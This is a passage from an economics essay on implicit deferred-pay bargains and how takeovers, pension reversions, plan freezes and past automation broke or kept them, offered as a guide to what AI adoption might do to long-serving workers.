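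Other studies found bigger effects on head-office jobs than on pay. Lichtenberg and Siegel, in *The Effect of Takeovers on the Employment and Wages*, used census records on American manufacturers that changed owners between 1977 and 1982, whether or not the sale was hostile. Employment growth was about 16% lower at head offices that changed hands than at those that didn't, but only 5% lower at factories. Rosett (1990), in *Do Union Wealth Concessions Explain Takeover Premiums?*, found no statistically significant change in union wage growth after takeovers. Conyon, Girma and colleagues (1999), in *The impact of mergers and acquisitions on profitability and employee remuneration*, found that wages rose after acquisitions in British manufacturing between 1979 and 1991. But their sample covers mergers in general, and the theory applies only to hostile takeovers.

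Better evidence that managers affect pay comes from state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. In *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (1998) found that wages rose by 1% to 2%, or about $500 a year, at companies incorporated in states that passed such laws. Managers who felt safer paid their workers more, which fits Shleifer and Summers's picture of loyal managers, but they might also have done so just to avoid arguments with staff.

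### How employers took pension surpluses

Pensions allow a more direct test because the formula shows what the employer owes and what the worker expects beyond that. In the earlier example, the employer owed a 50-year-old worker a pension of $30,000 a year, but he expected $45,000 for the same service because later raises would increase it. An employer that funds its plan for those raises sets aside enough to pay the $45,000. If it terminates the plan, it has to pay for only $30,000, and a third of the money becomes surplus.

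Pension surpluses were unusually large in the early 1980s. The New York Fed's *Corporate Use of Pension Overfunding* attributes this mainly to a boom in share prices, which raised the value of pension plans' investments, and to high interest rates, which reduced the sum a plan had to hold to pay a given pension later.

Employers could not legally withdraw the surplus from a continuing pension plan. Ippolito's *Tenuous Property Rights* describes how they got round this by terminating the plan, buying annuities from an insurer to cover the pensions they legally owed, and keeping what was left. Often they set up essentially the same plan the next day and gave workers credit for their past service. Those workers could still expect their full pension, although the employer had removed the money behind the part it did not legally owe. Workers lost that part if the employer opened no new plan or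 switched to a defined-contribution plan.

Tax rules had let employers recover a pension surplus only if it resulted from an actuary's mistake or the firm was in financial trouble. In the early 1980s, the Internal Revenue Service decided that an employer could keep the surplus after any termination that met its legal obligations, even if it terminated the plan solely to get the money. Ippolito argues that the old rules had made pension promises believable and that this decision removed that protection. Through 1986, employers terminated about 1,500 plans with surpluses of more than $1 million each and took about $20 billion in all.

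Whether the surplus that firms took from terminated pension plans belonged to workers is disputed. VanDerhei (1989) told Congress in *The Role of Pension Plans in the Market for Corporate Control* that many financial economists saw no reason to restrict these reversions, because workers received everything the plan legally owed them and, they believed, the share price already included the surplus. But Mitchell and Mulherin (1989), in *The Stock Price Response to Pension Terminations*, found that share prices rose around the time companies filed to terminate their plans, which suggests investors had not been sure that shareholders would get the money. Bhagat and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the average surplus would otherwise have gone to employees, so the full reversion overstates what workers lost.

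### Did takeovers cause the reversions?

Pontiff, Shleifer and Weisbach (1990) studied 413 takeovers in *Reversions of Excess Pension Assets after Takeovers*. Within two years, 15.1% of hostile acquirers had taken surplus assets from a pension plan, compared with 8.4% of friendly ones. These withdrawals, called reversions, averaged about 11% of the takeover premium in the cases where they occurred. If that average holds for hostile takeovers, reversions covered less than 2% of the total premium paid in hostile takeovers. Pontiff and colleagues concluded that hostile buyers did break implicit contracts, but that reversions were too small to be the main source of their gains.

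Mitchell and Mulherin started from the pension terminations instead. Of 313 terminations between 1980 and 1987, only 34, or 10.9%, came within a year after a takeover. Over the same period, 21.9% of a general sample of 1,158 companies were taken over, so Mitchell and Mulherin saw no sign that takeovers caused the terminations. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 10.9% covers only takeovers in the year before a termination, while the 21.9% covers takeovers at any time in eight years. Their evidence is also compatible with that of Pontiff and colleagues, because hostile buyers could be nearly twice as likely as friendly ones to take a pension surplus even though most of the employers that took one had not been taken over.

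Ippolito and William James studied leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money. The companies in 169 such deals terminated 89 pension plans within a year. They re-established 22 of the plans, replaced 27 with defined-contribution plans and left 40 without a successor. Plant closures and weak finances explained many of the 40 terminations without a successor, but not the 27 switches to defined-contribution plans. But about one in four terminations at companies without a buyout also ended in a defined-contribution plan, so this kind of breach did not depend on a buyout.

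Employers had other reasons to want the pension money. Several studies that VanDerhei reviewed found more reversions at companies with heavy debts. Petersen (1992), in *Pension Reversions and Worker-Stockholder Wealth Transfers*, compared the explanations and found evidence that companies terminated plans partly to escape implicit promises of future pay, but also because of taxes and the need for finance. The first motive is the most relevant to AI because a company can have it without a new owner or financial trouble.

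### What the tax on reversions did

Congress introduced a 10% tax on reversions in 1986, on top of ordinary corporate tax. Petersen estimates that it reduced terminations for reversion by 36% that year. Employers still took about $2 billion a year in reversions in 1987 and 1988, and Congress raised the rate to 15% in 1988 and 50% in 1990. At the 50% rate, an employer kept 16 cents of each dollar after both taxes. Employers that shared a quarter of the surplus with workers paid a 20% rate instead. According to Ippolito, these taxes ended terminations for reversion.

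They also discouraged employers from building up a surplus that they could no longer get back. Ippolito followed 1,900 plans, valuing their obligations at the same interest rate throughout. In 1986, the typical plan held $125 for every $100 it would owe on termination, but by 1995 it held only $107, so workers' expected pensions had less money behind them. Some employers used the surplus without paying the tax by converting their plans into "cash-balance" plans, which credit each worker with a notional account, and using the surplus to fund later contributions. The employer still had to pay the pension it already legally owed, but workers lost the gain they had expected from later raises.

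Ippolito thinks the reversions and conversions made workers elsewhere distrust their own employers. His model shows how expensive this could be for an honest firm. Suppose workers can get $1 of total pay at a firm with a defined-contribution plan, where the pension is safe. Another firm offers a wage of w and a defined-benefit pension with the same present value, but workers think there is a probability ν that they will never receive the pension. To attract them, the firm must offer

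w = 1 / (2 − ν)

If workers fully trust the firm, a wage of 50 cents and a pension of 50 cents are enough. If they see a 20% risk of losing the pension, each must rise to about 56 cents. Workers can't tell which firms will keep their promises, so a firm that always does must pay $1.11 for work that costs its rival $1. It will probably switch to a defined-contribution plan too, and each switch gives workers at the remaining firms another reason to doubt their pensions.

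AI could set off this kind of unravelling, but reversions were probably only one cause of the decline in defined-benefit pensions. The share of pension participants in defined-benefit plans was already falling in the late 1970s, before reversions became common. The studies that Ippolito cites attribute about half of the later decline to jobs moving to smaller, non-union and service firms, which had always preferred defined-contribution plans.

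### How far the comparison with AI holds

Unlike a takeover, which changes who runs a company, AI changes what its workers' labour is worth. TWA's pilots could fly as many planes after Icahn arrived as before, so what he saved on their pay was what they lost. In the earlier example of the $30,000 AI system, however, most of the saving was not money the firm owed. Layoffs after a firm adopts AI are therefore weaker evidence of a broken promise than layoffs after a takeover.

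Companies that adopt AI may also have more reputation to lose than takeover buyers did. Neumark and Sharpe argued that a buyer who soon resells the company doesn't have to recruit workers who remember how it treated their predecessors. An employer that adopts AI usually keeps its name and managers, so it does have to recruit such workers if it still needs to hire.

Gokhale and colleagues found that the fall in senior jobs partly reversed in the years after a hostile takeover, perhaps because the new owners offered the old bargain to other workers. The apparent recovery could also arise if the later takeovers, which the researchers could follow for less time, were harsher. A firm whose AI system does the senior work may have no need to offer that bargain again. Its former employees may also find it harder to recover. A manager who lost his job after a takeover could look for similar work elsewhere,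 but AI may have reduced the value of that work at every firm.

The companies that stayed independent are probably the best guide to what AI could do. They had neither new owners nor a technology that replaced their staff, yet on average they cut a larger share of jobs than the acquired companies. Competition from rivals that use AI could put managers under similar pressure.

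## What did workers lose when pension plans were terminated or frozen?

The employers that took pension surpluses in the 1980s had more money in their plans than the law required. Workers can lose benefits they have already earned when a plan has too little money, and they lose benefits they expected to earn later when a solvent employer freezes its plan. American law now protects workers fairly well against losing earned benefits but hardly at all against losing future ones.

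### Studebaker in 1963

In 1963 the carmaker Studebaker closed its largest plant, in South Bend, Indiana, and terminated the workers' pension plan. According to the PBGC, the federal pension insurer that Congress later set up, about 3,600 older, retired workers received their full benefits. Roughly 4,000 employees who were still working, many with decades of service, received about 15% of what they had expected, and thousands of workers under 40 received nothing.

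Studebaker had promised far more in pensions than it had paid into the plan. Employers in that period often gave workers credit for years served before a plan began, and paid for those years gradually. At South Bend, retirees had first claim on the fund, and their pensions used up nearly all of it. The employees who received 15% were mostly aged 40 to 59 with at least ten years' service, so the loss fell hardest on people in mid-career. At 15%, the 50-year-old in the earlier example would have kept the equivalent of $4,500 of the $30,000 annual pension he had earned.

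Studebaker kept making cars elsewhere until 1966. But pension plans at the time commonly limited workers' claims to the money already in the fund, so the workers could not make the company pay the rest of their promised pensions.

The United Auto Workers had anticipated this problem. *The Most Glorious Story of Failure in the Business* (Wooten 2001) traces the union's concern to an earlier plan termination at Packard, the carmaker that had merged with Studebaker. That termination persuaded the union's president, Walter Reuther, that members needed protection against a plan running out of money, and in the early 1960s the union drew up a proposal for "pension reinsurance". The South Bend closure gave the union an example that politicians would notice. Senator Jacob Javits introduced a pension reform bill in 1967, and Congress passed ERISA in 1974.

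### What ERISA protects

ERISA addressed each way Studebaker's workers had lost out. The youngest had no legal right to a pension, so the law limited how long a plan could make workers wait before their benefits vested. The limit for full vesting is now seven years. Vesting alone would have given them a claim on an empty fund, so ERISA also required employers to make minimum contributions. If a plan still runs short, the PBGC takes it over and pays the benefits up to a legal limit. Employers pay premiums for this insurance. ERISA also introduced reporting and disclosure rules to help employees understand their plan's finances, as the law firm Carlton Fields explains in *Studebaker From Coupe to Coup* (2024).

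These rules cover only the benefits that workers have already earned.

### United Airlines in 2005

United Airlines, which had entered bankruptcy in 2002, won a judge's permission to terminate its four pension plans in May 2005. The PBGC's director gave Congress the figures the following month in *Testimony of Bradley D. Belt* (2005):

| Plan | Members | Assets | Benefits earned | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
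| Pilots | 14,100 | $2.8 billion | $5.7 billion | 49% |
| Ground employees | 36,100 | $1.3 billion | $4.0 billion | 33% |
| Flight attendants | 28,600 | $1.4 billion | $3.3 billion | 42% |
| Management, administrative and public contact | 42,700 | $1.5 billion | $3.8 billion | 39% |
| Total | 121,500 | $7.0 billion | $16.8 billion | 42% |

The PBGC covered $6.6 billion of the $9.8 billion shortfall, and members lost the other $3.2 billion. For every $100 of pension they had earned, the plans held $42, insurance added $39 and members lost $19. Studebaker's mid-career workers had lost about $85 of every $100.

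Losses varied widely around the average. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR reported that the uninsured $3.2 billion was made up of benefits above the insurance ceiling and recent improvements that the insurance did not yet fully cover. For plans that ended in 2005, the ceiling was about $45,600 a year for someone retiring at 65, and lower for anyone who retired earlier. The ceiling hurt pilots in particular, because they had large pensions and federal rules then required them to stop flying at 60. Belt warned that some members could lose at least half their benefits.

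Others lost little. United's chief executive told the Senate in *Testimony of Glen F. Tilton* (2005) that retired flight attendants would keep nearly all of their pensions, and that employees other than pilots could avoid much of the loss by working until 65. He had an obvious interest in making the cuts sound mild, but his account fits how the ceiling works. MarketWatch reported in 2006 that some of the retirees with the steepest cuts had also lost "non-qualified" pensions, which are extra benefits promised outside the main plan and not insured by the PBGC.

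Under these rules, the insurer would probably have paid the 50-year-old in the earlier example his full earned pension of $30,000 a year from age 65, because it is below the ceiling. The exception is if part of it came from a recent improvement. But he would have lost the $15,000 a year he expected from later raises, because the insurer uses salary and service at the date of termination.

United had broken no funding rule. It put no cash into its pilots' plan between 2000 and 2004, because the rules let it use credits for contributions it had made in the 1990s. The rules also let companies average asset values over five years and interest rates over four, which hid the damage after share prices fell. The pilots' plan looked fully funded on the official measure, so United never had to warn its members. When US Airways' pilots' plan ended, it was 94% funded on that measure but held only 33%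 of what it needed. The Government Accountability Office (2005), which audits the government for Congress, found that the terminations at the two airlines cost workers and retirees $5.3 billion in benefits and the insurer $9.7 billion.

The PBGC received about $1.6 billion from United to settle its claims and shared the money with plan members, as the law requires. United later became profitable, but nobody could force it to take the plans back. Belt also reported that the heads of rival airlines thought United would gain an unfair advantage and might try to terminate their own plans in response.

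### How a freeze or conversion works

An employer that freezes its plan can usually pay all it owes, unlike an insolvent company such as United. Suppose the employer in the earlier example freezes its plan when the worker is 50 and earns $80,000. After that, neither additional service nor raises will increase his pension. He will still receive $30,000 a year from age 65, and the employer will normally start paying into a 401(k) account for him, or pay more into the one he has.

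A worker whose traditional pension is frozen loses the later years of accrual, when the pension grows fastest. Rauh, Stefanescu and Zeldes (2020) calculate in *Cost saving and the freezing of corporate pension plans* that a typical plan costs the employer about 2% of salary a year for a new employee of 25, but more than 25% for a 60-year-old with 35 years' service. A 401(k) contribution is usually the same percentage of salary at every age.

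Converting to a cash-balance plan has a similar effect, because it removes the steep accrual late in a worker's career. The employer calculates what the worker's earned pension is worth today and enters that sum as the opening balance of his notional account. For a pension of $30,000 a year, the balance would be about $180,000 if the interest rate is 5% and he lives for twenty years after retiring. Each year the employer credits the account with interest and a percentage of his salary. The employer still bears the investment risk, and the law still treats the plan as a defined-benefit plan.

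These are rough results for the same worker if his salary rises to $120,000 by age 65. The contribution rates are averages from Rauh and colleagues' data.

| What the employer does when he is 50 | Yearly retirement income from 65 |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old plan | $72,000 |
| Freezes it and pays 2.6% of salary into a 401(k) | About $34,300 |
| Converts it to a cash-balance plan and credits 4.1% of salary | About $36,700 |

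The worker loses more than $35,000 a year either way. Only $15,000 of that could be part of his deferred balance, and the employer could replace the rest with higher wages if it had to. A 25-year-old colleague might gain from the change, since 4.1% of salary is about twice what the old plan added for someone that age.

Older employees challenged the first big conversions in court as violations of ERISA's rules against age discrimination. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that IBM's conversion was age-neutral, and that year the Pension Protection Act set out how employers could convert plans lawfully. *Breaking the Implicit Contract* (Patki 2021), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, concludes that the ruling and the act gave employers the legal cover they needed. By 2019, employers had frozen or converted about half of all private single-employer defined-benefit plans, affecting more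 than 6.3 million workers.

At large companies, terminations account for much less of the decline in defined-benefit plans than freezes do. Of the firms in the 2017 Fortune 500, 58% offered new hires a defined-benefit plan in 1998, but only 16% did in 2017. Rauh and colleagues attribute 25 percentage points of that 42-point fall to freezes that stopped all employees from earning further benefits, 15 points to firms closing plans to new employees only, and 2 points to terminations.

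### How Britain treats the same losses

The British steelmaker Allied Steel and Wire collapsed in 2002 with too little money in its pension plans. As at Studebaker, pensioners had first claim. Two former employees stood to receive only 20% and 49% of the pensions they had earned, and in *Robins v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2007) the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain had not protected them adequately. By then Britain had created an insurer, the Pension Protection Fund. It generally pays full pensions to people who have passed their plan's retirement age when the employer fails, and 90% to those who have not.

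Britain and the United States differ more in what happens after a freeze. A British plan must increase a worker's earned pension with inflation until he reaches retirement age, up to 2.5% a year for service since April 2009 and 5% for earlier service. If inflation were 2.7% a year, the rate of salary growth in the running example, these rules would raise the worker's $30,000 pension to between $43,000 and the $45,000 he had expected. An American employer would still owe $30,000. The law can therefore protect much of the expected part of a pension without requiring the employer to keep the plan open.

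### What firms saved

Rauh and colleagues estimated how much American firms saved by freezing their pension plans. They used the plans' official filings for 1999 to 2010, which show how many employees of each age and length of service a plan covers. They calculated the pension benefits employees would have earned without the freeze, then subtracted the extra 401(k) contributions that firms made.

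In the first year of a freeze, firms avoided pension accruals worth 6.1% of payroll and paid an extra 2.6% into 401(k) accounts, for a net saving of 3.5%. In the long run, they saved 13.5% of everything they would pay existing employees over the rest of their careers. This saving was much larger because those employees would have reached the years when the old plan was expensive. An employee with $1 million of future salary would lose about $135,000 on average, assuming that staff would have joined and left at the same rate without the freeze.

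Most of the saving came from older staff. Over ten years, firms saved the equivalent of 21% of a year's payroll on employees aged 50 to 65, and 18% on those aged 35 to 49. For employees aged 20 to 34, the new contributions mostly made up for the lost pension. Workers might accept a smaller contribution because they prefer an account they can control and take to another job, but young workers have more reason to value that than 60-year-olds do. Rauh and colleagues therefore think part of the saving came from breaking implicit contracts with long-serving workers.

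Another of their results suggests that broken promises can't explain all of the savings. Firms that froze cash-balance plans, which have little or no late-career accrual to withdraw, still saved 5.8% of payroll over ten years, compared with 8.1% for firms that froze traditional plans. Some workers may have preferred a smaller 401(k) contribution, or these firms may have cut total pay because they could. The 13.5% is best read as an upper limit on what firms saved by avoiding deferred pay, since it also includes pension that employees would have earned through future work.

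It is also unclear how far firms were trying to escape deferred pay. Rauh and colleagues found that firms that froze their plans would otherwise have faced accruals averaging 0.41% of company assets the next year, compared with 0.26% at firms that did not freeze. But this is largely because the freezing firms had bigger payrolls relative to their assets, and the difference disappears when they measure accruals against payroll. Patki, who used a much larger sample, found that poor plan funding was the main predictor of a freeze and that the age of the workforce mattered little. Employers' total contributions to these plans had jumped from $26 billion in 2000 to $124 billion in 2003 after share prices fell, so many firms were under financial pressure. A recent takeover did not make a freeze significantly more likely, so existing managers were evidently willing to stop accruals without one.

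### Did firms raise other pay?

If workers had been earning exactly what they produced, a firm that cut their pensions would have had to raise their wages or lose them to rivals. Rauh and colleagues looked for such raises in 72 freezes with salary data from before and after. Average salary growth fell from 4.35% a year before the freeze to 2.56% in the year after it. At comparison firms, growth in that year averaged between 3.7% and 5.7%, depending on the choice of comparison.

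Patki also found no evidence that wages rose to make up for the lost pensions. Average pay at firms that froze their plans fell by about 2.5% relative to other firms, and the gap took around ten years to close. Some of this drop may reflect changes in the workforce, since average pay falls when well-paid older staff retire. Firms under financial strain might also have given smaller raises even without a freeze. In both studies, workers were compensated mainly through extra 401(k) contributions, which in the first year replaced about 43 cents of each dollar of lost accrual.

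### How older workers responded

A freeze gives older workers a reason to retire sooner, because staying in the job no longer adds to their pension, but also a reason to work longer, because they will be poorer in retirement than they had planned. To see which mattered more, Patki linked pension filings to employment records and compared workers aged 50 to 70 at firms that froze or converted their plans between 2001 and 2014 with similar workers at firms that did not.

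| Age at the freeze | Employment in the first six years | Employment after about eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 55 | Little change | 1.5 to 3.3 points higher |
| 56 to 64 | 1.0 to 1.7 points lower | 1.2 to 2.1 points higher |

Many workers in their early fifties had the most to lose because they had not yet reached the plan's early-retirement age, when a traditional pension often jumps in value. Many of them seem to have made up for the loss by working longer. Among those aged 56 to 64, some who were already close to retiring left early, while others stayed years longer than they otherwise would have. Workers over 65 were also 1.2 to 4.5 percentage points more likely to keep working after a freeze, because the old plans had penalised them for retiring late, though the estimates for this group are less precise.

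### Did firms pay a price in hiring or retention?

The reputation argument implies that employees who have seen their firm break a promise will leave, or at least that replacements will be harder to find. In the year after a freeze, the share of workers aged 50 to 55 who moved to another employer rose by 1.4 percentage points from a normal rate of 2.9%. Among those aged 56 to 64, it rose by 0.8 points from 2.8%. But both groups then became less likely than similar workers elsewhere to change employers. Patki calls it ironic that people made up for their losses by staying longer with the firms that had caused them. Few other employers offered them full-time work on comparable terms.

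*Pension Reform and Labor Supply* (2025), a study of American public school teachers, also found that more teachers stayed when a pension cut made early retirement less generous. Their pupils' results improved very slightly. Teachers who stayed because they couldn't afford to retire may still resent their employer.

There is less evidence on hiring. In Patki's data, firms that froze their plans became about 2.5% smaller than comparable firms, and the gap again lasted about ten years. These firms may have had trouble recruiting, but they may also have been weaker businesses, and small firms in particular were more likely to make deep job cuts just after a freeze. Rauh and colleagues found no consistent difference in employment growth, though they had no data on new hires at individual plans. Neither study measured whether the remaining employees put in less effort.

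Legal protection seems to have restrained employers more than the fear of losing staff did. Several American states protect the pensions that public employees have yet to earn as well as those they have already earned, and by Patki's count, full freezes have affected fewer than 0.5% of eligible state and local government workers. Governments also face less competition than firms, so the law may not explain the whole difference. Private employers could save up to 13.5% of their existing staff's future pay by freezing their plans, and studies found only a brief rise in departures and perhaps slightly slower growth. These effects may have been small because so many employers froze their plans at around the same time. Workers who were angry about a freeze at one large company would often have found that its competitors had stopped offering traditional pensions too.

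## What did earlier automation do to long-serving workers?

Employers that froze pensions or took pension surpluses were cutting the cost of work they still needed. Automation removes the need for some work, and AI may do the same. Researchers who studied past automation did not measure how much deferred pay firms owed, so the best evidence of whether firms kept their promises is who lost their jobs, how much those workers lost and what firms paid them. Older and long-serving workers usually lost most, though firms don't always seem to have singled them out. On the American West Coast, dock employers paid their established workers to accept automation, but the deal excluded other workers.

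### Telephone operators

By 1920 AT&T, the main American telephone company, was the country's largest private employer. About half of its employees were operators, nearly all women, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T installed mechanical switches, which let callers dial numbers themselves, in more than half of the network. Smaller cities usually changed over all at once.

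In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed 16,253 telephone operators from the 1920 census to the 1930 census, and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. Many of the women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers traced them through genealogists' online family trees. They compared operators in cities that did and did not automate, and compared both groups with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

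| Age at the first census | Effect of automation on the chance of still being an operator ten years later | Effect on the chance of having any job |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | 5 points lower | 3 points lower (not statistically significant) |
| 21 to 25 | 8 points lower | 3 points lower (not statistically significant) |
| 26 and over | 12 points lower | 7.5 points lower |

Older operators lost more jobs mainly because more of them would otherwise have stayed. Without automation, operators over 25 were about 40 percentage points more likely than similar women to be working as operators ten years later. For those aged 16 to 20, the difference was 17 points. Automation removed roughly 30% of the difference in each group, so AT&T does not seem to have targeted its older staff. It still needed operators for long-distance and emergency calls, which were more complex and required experience.

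High turnover made the change easier for AT&T. Turnover was as high as 40% a year, according to internal memos, and an exchange needed two to three years of preparation before it could switch to dialling. At 40% turnover, a company that stopped hiring would lose 64% of its operators in two years and 78% in three. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% after automation, so AT&T could have made most of the cuts without dismissing anyone, but it did dismiss some. The Women's Bureau, a federal agency, surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities a year later and found that 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, many at lower pay.

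Ten years later, former operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less than those of operators from cities without automation. This probably understates what long-serving operators lost. Feigenbaum and Gross didn't have each woman's own pay in both censuses, so they used the typical pay of her occupation, which doesn't capture the loss of a seniority raise. They also had no data on length of service, so we can't tell how much deferred pay, if any, the operators lost.

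Women who entered the labour market later did much better. Those aged 16 to 25 were as likely to have a job after automation as before, because more became secretaries, typists and waitresses. The typical pay of their occupations fell by only about 1%. With AI, by contrast, young workers in exposed occupations have so far fared worse than experienced ones.

### Dutch firms that automated

More recently, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023) used Dutch firms' reported spending on automation between 2000 and 2016 in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*. Firms tend to automate in bursts, so the researchers could track a firm's existing workers before and after a large investment and compare them with workers at firms that made one later. An early version of the paper covered 36,490 firms and about 5 million workers, according to Gizmodo's *The Trickle Down Disaster of Automation*.

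Workers at the automating firms became more likely to leave, and lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings over five years. Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss to fewer days worked. The loss was larger for older workers, those with a middle level of education and those at smaller firms. *Automatic Reaction*, their 2019 draft, also found larger losses among longer-serving workers, and calculated that state benefits replaced only part of the lost pay.

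The 9% is an average over everyone who worked at the firm, and most of them probably lost little or nothing. If each worker who lost a job because of automation lost a quarter of their pay for five years, or 125% of a year's earnings, about 7% of the staff would have to lose their jobs to produce that average. The draft found little change in wage rates, which suggests that firms did not generally break the bargain by cutting the pay of workers who stayed, and that any that broke it did so mainly by letting workers go. Dutch law makes it harder to dismiss employees than American law does, so losses at American firms could be larger.

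### Automating jobs that pay above the market rate

A firm has more reason to automate a job that pays more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Economists call the excess a rent. It can come from a union, profit sharing, or extra pay meant to discourage shirking. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms direct automation towards jobs with high rents, and that this makes automation less productive than it looks.

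Suppose a machine can do either of two jobs for $55,000 a year, and the workers in both could earn and produce $50,000 elsewhere. One job pays $50,000 and the other pays $60,000. The firm automates only the second job, which saves it $5,000. The worker loses $10,000, so the firm and the worker together are $5,000 worse off, because the machine costs $5,000 more than the worker can produce elsewhere.

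Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the size of this effect in the United States from 1980 to 2016 by comparing groups of workers with different exposure to automation. Wages also became more equal within exposed groups, as one would expect if automation removed the best-paid jobs first. They attribute 52% of the growth in inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, and about a fifth of that 52% to lost rents. They also estimate that the inefficient loss of rents cancelled 60% to 90% of automation's productivity gains.

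A late-career wage in a deferred-pay bargain looks like a rent, because the worker earns more than he produces or could earn elsewhere. Firms therefore face the same temptation, even though the worker has already paid for the higher wage by accepting less when he was young. But the estimates don't show how much of the lost rent was deferred pay. They also describe groups of workers rather than people with long service, so they can't show whether losses grew with tenure.

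### What long-serving workers lose with their jobs

The standard estimate of how much long-serving workers' earnings fall when they lose their jobs comes from Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). They used Pennsylvania records from 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had been with an employer for at least six years and left when it was making deep job cuts. Years later, these workers were still earning about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Their earnings had begun to fall about three years before they left.

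Later estimates are also high. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied American men with at least three years at their employer who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The present value of their lost earnings averaged 1.4 years' pay if the national unemployment rate was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8%.

These losses don't measure broken promises, because workers can lose pay for other reasons too. Suppose the worker in the running example earns $120,000, produces $100,000 and can find a new job that pays only $90,000. He loses $30,000 a year, or 25%. Of this, $20,000 is deferred pay that his old firm had promised him, and $10,000 is the value of skills that are useful only at that firm, or of a job that suited him unusually well. A colleague with an identical earnings record might produce $120,000 because he knows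 the firm's systems so well. He would also lose $30,000 a year if he had to take a $90,000 job, but none of it would be deferred pay.

Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) tried to separate the causes of lost earnings in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, which covers people in Washington State who lost jobs during the Great Recession. Only 17% of the earnings loss came from moving to employers that paid everyone less. More than half of the fall in hourly wages came from losing a good match between a worker and an employer. The value of a match here is any pay that the worker's general earning power and the employer's general pay level don't explain, so some of it could be seniority pay.

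Mass layoffs also differ from automation in that they often happen at firms in financial trouble, which may be unable to pay what they have promised. A firm that can afford to invest in new technology can more often pay the deferred compensation it owes.

### How dock employers bought out old work rules

Shipping companies on the American West Coast made such a payment in 1960. Their association, the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), had long wanted to use more machinery and fewer men, but the work rules of the dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), prevented it. In 1959 the employers agreed to put $1.5 million into a fund for the workers during negotiations. The two sides reached a full agreement on 18 October 1960.

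The rules that the union gave up had protected a great deal of work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), eight longshoremen customarily worked each hatch of a ship, with four resting while the other four worked. The agreement set a new minimum of four, plus extra men for cargo that had to be moved by hand. It also ended the requirement that crews unload cargo from a truck's pallet onto the pier and then load it onto another pallet before it went aboard. Wherever methods had changed, it lifted the limit of 2,100 pounds per load. Employers could now install labour-saving machinery without union opposition, though the union could still object to unsafe or exhausting work.

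In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, which brought the fund to $29 million. They also promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of automation. The fund had several uses:

- **Pay guarantee:** At least $11 million was for topping up the wages of fully registered men if new methods cut their average work below 35 hours a week.
- **Retirement:** A man with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 at 65, on top of his pension. If he retired between 62 and 65, he could take it as $220 a month for three years. The sum was worth about a year and a half of basic pay for a 35-hour week.
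- **Compulsory early retirement:** If the two sides or an arbitrator decided to retire older men early to shrink the workforce, those men would receive another $100 a month until they were 65.
- **Death and disability:** The fund paid up to $5,000 on death and up to $7,920 for permanent disability.

The written terms made these promises much easier to enforce than an ordinary expectation of seniority pay. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) set up a jointly controlled trust and sent disputes to an arbitrator. If the union stopped work in violation of the agreement, the employers could reduce their payments by up to $13,650 a day. But the employers also capped their costs. If the fund ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion, and the pay guarantee did not cover hours lost to a fall in trade.

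At first, the employers seemed to have paid for more protection than the men needed. Trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that $13 million remained in the fund in 1966. The union voted to pay most of it to 10,000 full-time longshoremen as $1,200 bonuses. The next agreement raised the retirement payment to $13,000 but dropped the 35-hour guarantee.

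This turned out to be bad timing, because shipping containers brought the biggest productivity gains in the late 1960s. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* puts the labour needed for a ship at 11,088 hours before containers and about 850 afterwards. The men won a new guarantee only after a long strike. From February 1972, employers promised fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week.

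The number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen in the union fell 31%, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). Limits on new hiring eased the effect on existing staff. Lincoln Fairley, who had been the union's research director and took part in the negotiations, later judged that the longshoremen's setback was "only temporary", Air Freight News reports. He was hardly neutral, but the fully registered men do seem to have done well for workers whose labour was so much less needed.

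Partially registered workers, known as "B men", did much worse. They had no share in the 1960 fund. The historian Lim notes that many of them were young or Black, and that their number grew during the years of mechanisation. In San Francisco, 82 B men lost their jobs in 1963, without just cause in Lim's view, and spent seventeen years fighting the union and the employers in court. The 1972 guarantee included B men, but initially for half as many hours as fully registered workers. People who would have become longshoremen in earlier decades got nothing, though neither the employers nor the union had promised them anything.

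The settlement shows that a firm can share its gains from automation and still profit from it. But the longshoremen could demand a share because they had written work rules that the employers wanted to remove and a union that could close the ports. Few office workers have similar rules or a union with that much power.

### Computers and retirement

In *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, Hudomiet and Willis (2021) found that the spread of personal computers opened a skills gap between younger and older workers. In occupations that adopted computers quickly, older workers' wages suffered and they tended to retire earlier. The effect faded as later groups of older workers arrived with computer skills.

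Friedberg (2003), in *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, found that older people who used computers at work retired later than those who did not. This may be partly because people who plan to work longer have more reason to learn to use them. She also found that people close to retirement used computers less, and that age alone was not the main reason.

When older workers struggle to use a tool, a firm has more reason to part with them, but mastering the tool can make them worth their late-career wages. Bessen and colleagues found no earnings losses when Dutch firms invested in computers, though they did find losses with other automation. This suggests that technology that mainly assists people threatens the bargain much less.

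### How AI differs

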